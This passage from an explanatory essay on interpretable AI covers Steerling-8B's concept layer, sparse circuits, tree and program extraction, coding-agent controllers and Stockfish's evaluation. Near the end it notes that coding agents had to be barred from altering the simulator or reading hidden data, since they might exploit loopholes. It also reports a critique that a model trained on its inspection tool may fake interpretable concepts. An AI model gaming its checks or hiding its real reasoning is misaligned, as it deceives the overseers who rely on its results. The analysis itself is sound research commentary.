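| Law (named) | 0.9 × (2, 1) | (1.8, 0.9) | 2.25 |
| Sport (named) | 0.2 × (1, 3) | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.50 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.5 × (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 |
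| Residual | what is left | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.10 |
| Hidden state | sum of the parts | (2.7, 0.8) | 3.10 |

Scoring the hidden state directly gives the same answer, 2.7 + 0.4 = 3.1, because this last step only multiplies and adds. Switching off "law" would lower the score to exactly 0.85.

The parts would add up just as exactly if the concepts were random lists of numbers, because the residual contains everything the concepts miss. The explanation is useful only if the concepts match their names and account for most of the total.

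Training adds three extra losses. The first rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts, the second trains the unnamed concepts to account for what the labelled concepts miss, and the third penalises overlap between the two groups. The labels show only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, so the first loss uses the probability that it appears at least once. If the scores at three positions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

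To limit leakage, the researchers often replaced the network's concept scores with the true labels during training. In a smaller trial model, they phased this out early and rated how well each concept's name matched the words the concept promoted most. The rating settled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when they kept using the true labels half the time. Training evidently pulls concepts away from their names when nothing prevents it.

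### How much of a prediction passes through named concepts

Guide Labs measures the concepts' share of a prediction by adding up the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs. In the "court" example, the concepts contribute 3.0 out of 3.1, or 97%. For Steerling-8B the average is 88%, rising to 89% after the model is trained to follow instructions. But this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, and Guide Labs does not give a separate share for the named ones, which could account for most of it or only a small part.

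Ignoring the signs of the contributions can also mislead. If the named concepts add 5 points, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 10 out of 11, or 91%, even though the concepts cancel out and the final score comes entirely from the residual.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version of the design that had no residual and rebuilt the hidden state from concepts alone. When the team later trained a smaller model with and without a residual, leaving it out lowered the score on a sentence-completion test from about 36% to 31%, so they kept the residual. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests. This is encouraging, but the model still had its unnamed concepts. Removing those as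 well would show how much the named concepts can do by themselves.

### What the concept layer costs

The researchers trained ordinary next-word predictors and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer, to measure how much the layer reduced performance. They report a small reduction that stayed constant over three orders of magnitude of computing power. However, the amounts of computing power they list for the concept models differ by a factor of only about 30, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of those amounts.

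The concept list stays the same size as the network grows, so the concept layer's share of all parameters falls from about 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest concept models at a disadvantage and, as the researchers acknowledge, probably makes concept models seem to improve faster with size than they do. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The prediction was good for such a large extrapolation, but it does not show how much the concept layer worsens the loss at this size. Measuring that would require training a second 8-billion-parameter model in the same way without the layer.

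Guide Labs instead compares Steerling-8B with models from other developers, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are average scores on seven tests before instruction training and six tests afterwards:

| Model | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
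| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the other six models, which fits the company's description of "within approximately 10%", and 23% below the best of them. After instruction training, it scores 26% below the others' average. Less computing power and a shortage of mathematics and code in the training text probably explain some of this, so the table does not isolate how much the concepts lower its scores either. It does show that a model with a concept layer can match some ordinary models of its size, though all of these models are far behind the best systems of late 2026.

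### Whether larger models become easier to understand

The researchers also found that the concept layer worked better as they used more computing power, contrary to what many people would expect. In Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), larger networks detected the labelled concepts more accurately and kept named and unnamed concepts further apart, while more training text made the concepts match their names more closely.

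The team used the small models to forecast these measures for Steerling-8B, first from computing power alone and then from network size and amount of text separately:

| Measure | Forecast from computing power | Forecast from size and text | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prediction through concepts | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Match between concepts and names (out of 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
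| Overlap of named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

Guide Labs emphasises that the overlap was lower than predicted, which is true of the simpler forecast. The more detailed forecast, which fitted the small models better, had predicted much less overlap than was found. Instruction training then raised the overlap to 2.86. The match with names also depends on ratings by the same language model that wrote the names.

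All the measures concern the concept layer, so these results do not show that larger models as a whole are easier to understand. That layer would make up less than 1% of the parameters in a much larger model, and the measures do not cover how the rest of the network computes its concept scores.

### Whether the concepts drive the answers

A sceptical forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that the model might appear interpretable without its concepts affecting its decisions. The post calls the method an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the output of the tool people use to inspect it. A network rewarded for displaying the right concepts may learn to display them while basing its decisions on other computations.

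The objection is wrong if taken literally, because each active concept contributes to the sum and deleting it changes the score. But the network could activate "law" for every legal text while the unnamed concepts determine which legal word comes next, in which case the explanation would be exact but nearly useless.

The best reply would be to show that changing a concept changes the text as its name suggests. The researchers tested this on 72 random concepts by adding each concept's list of numbers to the hidden state in several layers, a technique called steering. A language model then rated how strongly the concept appeared in the text and how well the text read, each from 0 to 2.

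| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering the first version | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering clearly works, although describing the concept in the prompt produced much better writing. In the first version, no amount of steering raised the model's own score much above zero for roughly a third of the concepts. The researchers thought this was because the model's training had not included steering, so the further training included short phases that rewarded the model for responding to it.

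The results show that people can use the concepts to control the model. The results are weaker evidence that the concepts explain its ordinary answers, because the researchers had trained the model to pass this kind of test. Researchers could check this more directly by deleting the named concepts that contributed most to an ordinary answer and seeing whether the text changes as their names suggest.

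Another problem is that a concept can influence words that have nothing to do with its name. When the researchers suppressed "academic and commercial publishing" by subtracting it, the scores for words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose. They added a rule to prevent this.

Even a perfect concept layer would explain only the last step of the model's computation. For the question about Dallas, the model might list "Texas" as a reason for answering "Austin" even if it had memorised the answer. Researchers would still have to trace the earlier layers to find out whether it had. Guide Labs accepts this limit and does not claim that people can understand the entire model.

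### Networks with most of their weights set to zero

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the earlier layers readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. This method needs no concept labels because people name the parts after training, when they have far fewer connections to follow.

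The researchers chose simple tasks, such as ending quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining part, called a circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model with a similar prediction loss. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

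The team also did the reverse, deleting only the circuit. Performance on the task fell sharply, so the model did depend on those parts. This is stronger evidence than Steerling's steering results, because it concerns what the model does without any special prompting or steering.

Setting more weights to zero made the models worse at predicting text. Larger networks offered a better balance between ability and interpretability, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than Steerling-8B has. They also tried "bridges", which translate between a sparse model and an ordinary one so that the sparse model can help explain the ordinary one. This could avoid the loss of ability, but it again raises the question of whether the explanation is faithful.

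*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked for the meaning of single weights and found it for a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones, far more than in ordinary models. The researchers add that a zero is trivially easy to interpret, since it means that two parts are not connected, so they can explain a large fraction of all the weights. This way of counting is generous, because if 99% of the weights were zero and people understood half of the others, they could explain 99.5% of the weights but only half of the connections.

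### Readable in Rudin's sense?

Neither kind of model can be read the way Rudin's three-rule list for predicting arrests can. Steerling-8B can have 160 active concepts for each word or word piece, so an answer with 200 of these can involve 32,000 contributions. Adding up the contributions over a passage gives a short list of the main concepts, but nobody can follow how the network computed the concepts' scores.

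Steerling is closer to the bird-recognising networks that Rudin's colleagues built, where people can check only the final sum. But those networks show a piece of a photograph for every part of the sum, while 128 of Steerling's 160 active concepts may have no name to check. A model with a small bottleneck could be easier to check. If a lender's model read applicants' letters and used only ten concepts, such as "mentions losing a job", a loan officer could compare all ten with the letter and work out the decision by hand.

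The sparse circuits meet Rudin's standard more fully, because a person can follow every step from the input to the answer. But each circuit covers only one simple task, and people would need to find and read a separate circuit for each other task the model can do.

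## Trees and programs produced by neural networks

People can also use a neural network to produce a decision tree or program they can read, then run that instead of the network. The network can stay opaque because people check what it produced. Researchers have used networks to grow decision trees since the 1990s, and language models now write programs that play games and control machines.

### Training a tree to copy a network

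Deep decision trees run short of training examples. In 1996, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik got around this with a program called Trepan. It was an early case of distillation, which means training one model to copy another. When too few real examples reach a question in the tree, Trepan invents more that would take the same path and has the neural network it is copying label them. A lender with ten real borrowers could grow a tree from thousands of invented ones, but the tree would also copy the network's mistakes.

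In 2017, Frosst and Hinton trained decision trees to copy a neural network's probabilities as well as its answers. If the network gives a handwritten digit a 90% chance of being a 7 and a 9% chance of being a 1, the tree can learn that this 7 looks slightly like a 1. A tree trained on ordinary labels classified 94.5% of test digits correctly. Copying the network raised this to 96.8%, about halfway to the network's 99.2%. But each question in the tree tested a weighted sum of all the pixels, so a person still had to guess what pattern it detected.

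The method also works for other readable models. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) trained networks of logic gates, each of which combines two yes-or-no inputs. These networks are hard to train because the error signal fades as it passes back through the layers, and a teacher network provides a stronger signal. Suh and Jha divide the teacher's scores by a "temperature" before turning them into probabilities. Scores of 5, 2 and 0 normally become about 95%, 5% and less than 1%, but with a temperature of 3 they become 64%, 24% and 12%, which gives the student much more information about the second and third choices. On 20 tabular datasets, accuracy improved by up to 15%, though the benefit varied, and the student sometimes beat its teacher. So a readable model may do badly because training missed a good version of it.

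### VIPER and the paddle that never misses

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted trees because computers can prove things about them. Their program, VIPER, starts with a network that has learned to play a game. Recording the network's moves and fitting a tree to them works badly, because the tree's small mistakes lead to positions that the network never reached. VIPER therefore lets the tree play too:

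1. The network plays several games, and VIPER records each position and the network's move.
2. VIPER draws a sample of these records, favouring positions where a wrong move would cost the most.
3. CART grows a tree from the sample.
4. The tree plays several games. VIPER records the positions it reaches, with the move the network would have made in each, and returns to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that plays best.

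One of the games involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. Suppose that when the pole is upright, the best move leads to 200 points and the worst to 198, a difference of 2. When the pole is leaning, the best leads to 180 and the worst to 20, a difference of 160. VIPER would be 80 times as likely to pick the record of the leaning pole, so more of the tree's questions would deal with situations where the choice of move greatly affects the score. For the Atari game Pong, this weighting produced a perfect tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together), while an older method without it needed 7,967.

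| Game | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running animal | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

In simplified Pong, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and loses if the ball gets past it. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never loses. They only had to show that a ball starting anywhere in the top half always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies after each return. They gave the tree and the rules of the game to a solver, a program that searches for any starting position where the claim fails.

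The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it, even though the tree had a perfect score in ordinary test games. The researchers added a question at the top of the tree so that it chose a safer move in such positions. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the revised tree never loses.

The original network did not fail from that position, but nobody could tell whether it failed from others. The researchers also measured how far the inputs in Atari Pong could change before the player chose a different move. The calculation took under 3 seconds per position for the tree. For a network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for each of four positions, and had not finished for a fifth after an hour.

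On three of the four games, the tree lost no points and was much easier to check. But the team could not prove that the Atari Pong tree never loses, because they had no exact description of how the game works. Their safety proof for the pole covered only ten time steps and used simplified physics.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's trees are too deep for anyone to work through by hand. Some of their size is unnecessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they do not offer the best possible balance of size and performance.

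### Trees whose questions a network answers

VIPER's trees received facts such as the position of the ball. *Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) describes a tree for photographs that keeps a neural network inside it. The network first turns a photograph into a list of features, and its last layer has a list of weights for each class, such as "dog". The researchers group classes with similar weights into the tree's branches and give each branch the average of its classes' weights.

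Suppose a photograph has the features (3, 1), and the weights are (2, 0) for dog, (1, 1) for cat and (0, 2) for truck. Dog and cat form a branch whose weights are the average of theirs, (1.5, 0.5). The branch scores 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 5 and truck scores 2, so the tree chooses the branch. Within the branch, dog scores 6 and cat scores 4, so the tree chooses dog. Further training teaches the network to make each choice correctly.

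These trees came within 1 percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary networks on three sets of small images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they reached 75.3% accuracy, within 2 points of a network and about 14 points above the best earlier tree-based method. A tree trained without images of zebras correctly classified a zebra as an animal and then as a hoofed animal.

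Wan and colleagues go too far in calling the result as interpretable as a decision tree. People can read the order of the choices, but the network bases each choice on unnamed features. The researchers added names such as "animal" afterwards from a dictionary of related nouns, and for ImageNet they could name only some of the branches. They also found that the choices depended on colour, shape and background as well as the type of object, so a branch called "animal" might partly detect a background such as grass.

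### Extracting a program from a small network

1a3orn's critics asked why people would keep running a network once they could translate it. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a program that does the whole translation automatically. MIPS trains a small network that reads a list one item at a time and carries a few numbers forward. It then simplifies the network's weights and looks for a pattern in the carried numbers.

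When a network had learned to add two binary numbers, its carried numbers always fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two yes-or-no facts, which turned out to be the digit just written and the digit to carry. MIPS then searched for the shortest formulas that updated them correctly. In words, its program is:

```
carry starts at 0
for each pair of digits, starting from the right:
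    write 1 if an odd number of the two digits and the carry are 1
    otherwise write 0
    set carry to 1 if at least two of the three were 1, otherwise to 0
```

This is ordinary column addition, which the network learned from examples. Other networks store whole numbers. If the carried values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, they differ by multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can replace them with 1, 2, 4 and 5.

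MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including parity, which requires such an enormous tree. The language model GPT-4 Turbo, given only examples, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. Today's language models are far more capable, so these results are a poor guide to how MIPS compares with them. MIPS failed when a network used a smoothly varying quantity instead of a fixed set of states, as some networks did to find the most common number in a list. The researchers also excluded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly.

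A program extracted from a neural network isn't always readable. For a task that adds up the last five numbers, the program from an unsimplified network had lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. The program from the simplified network just stored five numbers and added them. Both programs are exact, but only the second helps a reader understand the computation. Max Tegmark, one of the researchers, also has a plan with Steve Omohundro for AI whose code comes with proofs, which would require this kind of extraction to work on vastly larger networks.

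### Game programs that a language model keeps editing

Language models can now write the program themselves. To test game simulators without training a network, the software engineer Jiayi Weng asked Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to write programs that play the games. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) reports that the results improved once Codex did more than write a single file. Codex ran each program on full games, recorded the scores, studied videos and logs of the failures, edited the code and ran it again. It also simplified the code and checked that old abilities still worked. Weng calls this "heuristic learning" because the learning changes a set of written rules.

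In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and the highest possible score is 864. An early program scored 387. It never missed the ball, but the ball had settled into a loop that hit no more bricks. Codex found this in the video and added a rule that looks roughly like this:

```
if no points for 1,024 steps:
    aim 12 pixels to one side, then 12 to the other,
    then 6 to one side, then 6 to the other
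```

That raised the score to 507. A rule for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and the program reached 864 after Codex stopped the sideways aim from pulling the paddle away at the last moment. These versions read the ball's position from the game's memory. Codex later replaced that part with code that found the ball and paddle by their colours on the screen, and the program again scored 864.

Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, was harder. A rhythmic gait scored about 2,300, and tuning raised the score to about 3,200. Codex then had the program try dozens of small corrections in a physics simulator before each step and use the best one. The final version averaged about 6,000 over five runs, which Weng says is in the usual range for trained networks. But unlike a network trained in the usual way, the program can look ahead in an accurate simulator as it walks.

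To see whether Breakout and Ant were lucky choices, Weng repeated the process on 57 Atari games, with two kinds of input and three attempts for each, for a total of 342 runs. The agents received no human hints during the runs. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, the programs using screen images reached a median score of 0.81 across games after about 9.7 million steps. Two standard versions of PPO, a common method for training networks, reached 0.88 and 0.92 after 10 million, though the programs were well ahead after the first million. The programs' median rises to 1.18 if only the best run for each game counts, but that means picking the luckiest of six attempts. The comparison also excludes the computing that Codex used to read logs and write code.

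The clearest failure was Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with rare rewards. The best run scored 400 points by replaying a fixed route of 86 moves, so it would fail if anything changed. Weng also cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet in plain Python code with no neural network. A program can easily find a Breakout ball by its colour, but it can't tell dogs from wolves by colour alone.

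Weng gives no line counts for these programs and argues that length is a poor guide to how easy code is to maintain, because 500 well-organised lines can be easier to maintain than 80 lines that all affect one another. The programs did grow, though, and the Breakout player gained ball detectors, landing predictions, loop detection and a set of tests. Weng warns that a system that only adds rules will become "a big ball of mud", and says the agent must regularly merge old patches into simpler code.

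### Thirteen problems in controlling fluids

Engineers can reduce the drag on an object by blowing small jets into the flow around it, and they often train neural networks to time the jets. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, tested whether rules written by coding agents could do as well. The agents had the same number of simulation steps as the networks but, unlike Weng's Ant program, could not run a copy of the simulator to look ahead. The agents' best controller beat the best trained network in 8 of 13 tasks, matched it in 2 and lost in 3. The main agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, cost about $12 per task.

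One task is to keep a chaotic system known as the Lorenz attractor on one side, which means keeping a quantity x below zero. The controller is almost exactly a decision tree with three leaves:

```
x above −6.08?
  yes: action 2
  no:  x + 0.77 × (rate of change of x) above −5.83?
         yes: action 0
         no:  action 2
```

It keeps each choice for two steps. Another controller, which stirs a fluid, does not use its sensors and switches between two actions every 42 steps.

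Some controllers also made physical sense. One smooths waves in a falling film of liquid by responding to each wave 11 steps after sensing it, about the time the wave takes to reach the jet. With ten jets instead of five, the agent kept the same structure and changed a few numbers, including the delay, which fell from 11 steps to 8. In a turbulent channel, a short rule cut drag by almost 40% by comparing the flow at each point with the average along the wall, while the best network cut it by about 30%.

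These results are strong evidence that people sometimes use a network where a few lines of code would do. But the equal budgets are slightly misleading, because the coding agents had already learned about physics and control from vast amounts of text, while the trained networks started with no such knowledge. The controllers also vary in how much a reader can learn from them. One for reducing the drag on a cylinder multiplies each sensor reading by its own learned weight and adds up the results, much like a single unit of a neural network. It also scored below the best network, although it stayed stable when the researchers made the test five times longer and a PPO network did not.

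### Trees for tables with very few rows

A language model's general knowledge is especially useful when there are few examples. *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest questions for a tree from the column names alone, such as whether a patient is over 50. The model rates its confidence in each question from 1 to 10. An ordinary program then builds the tree, trying the highest-rated questions first and using Gini impurity on the few labelled rows to choose among them. The language model then reviews every path and can change the answer in a leaf if it is confident enough.

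The researchers compared the method with 17 others on 11 data sets and report that it was more accurate than existing methods when data were scarce. They split the work this way because language models wrote good single questions but poor whole trees. In a separate test, language models predicted much less accurately when the researchers hid the column names. Much of the benefit therefore comes from what the names mean.

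A language model's outside knowledge could correct an error in the data. For example, the model would probably flag a leaf that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk. But it could also add a common prejudice to a tree used for loan decisions. The finished tree shows each rule but not whether it came from the data or the language model, so a lender should keep a record of every leaf the model changed.

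### How Stockfish lost its handwritten evaluation

Weng argues that handwritten rules fell out of favour mainly because they took too much work to maintain. The chess program Stockfish is a good test of this claim, because volunteers had maintained and improved its rules for years. Stockfish searches through possible moves and scores each position it reaches. Its old evaluation calculated this score from concepts that chess experts had chosen, such as king safety.

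On 6 August 2020, Stockfish's programmers added a small neural network that calculates the score from basic facts about the position. It runs on an ordinary processor because each move changes only part of the calculation. *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that the network gained 93 Elo points in one test of 60,000 games and 89 in another of 40,000. A player rated 93 Elo points above an opponent should score about 63% of the available game points.

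The network went into Stockfish 12, released in September 2020. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers put the total improvement over Stockfish 11 at about 130 Elo points, though some of that came from other tuning. In the Computer Chess Index (2026), the gap is 168 points in the fastest games and 90 in the slowest. More time to search seems to partly make up for a weaker evaluation.

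The programmers kept the old evaluation for three more years, hoping its concepts would improve the network or the search, but they never did. According to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, by July 2023 the handwritten code made up about a quarter of Stockfish but added only about 2 points, so the programmers deleted it. The project's wiki, quoted on the Lichess forum, puts the old evaluation about 250 points behind the network. Stockfish 16.1, from February 2024, was the first release without it.

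This counts against Weng's explanation, because well-maintained rules still lost to a network. Chess may suit networks unusually well, since a position's value depends on many small patterns and a computer can easily generate millions of examples, whereas in Breakout and the fluid tasks a few quantities matter much more than the rest. Stockfish's programmers replaced only the part that evaluates positions, and the search is still ordinary code. No one has shown how much a modern coding agent could improve the old evaluation, but it would have to make up 250 points.

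### Checking a program without trusting its maker

The proof about the Pong tree holds no matter who or what produced the tree, because it covers the tree itself. Most of the programs here have no such proof, so people must rely on tests and on reading the code, and they may want to know how the maker behaved. Garnier and colleagues had to forbid their agents from changing the simulator or reading its hidden data. They warn that an agent without such limits may exploit loopholes instead of finding a real solution.

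Reading also takes time that people may not spend. At ten seconds a node, VIPER's tree for the running animal would take 27 hours to read. If each of Weng's 342 Atari runs produced only 200 lines, the total would be 68,400 lines. A person could read any one of these programs, but the method is attractive because agents work unattended. If an agent keeps editing a program after people start using it, as Weng proposes, they would have to check it again after every change. A solver can recheck a small tree in seconds, but a careful human reader would take longer.

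Each program also covers only one task. Codex wrote a Breakout player and a separate Ant controller, and a new task would require another program from Codex. The general ability to work out what to write remains in the language model, which nobody can read.
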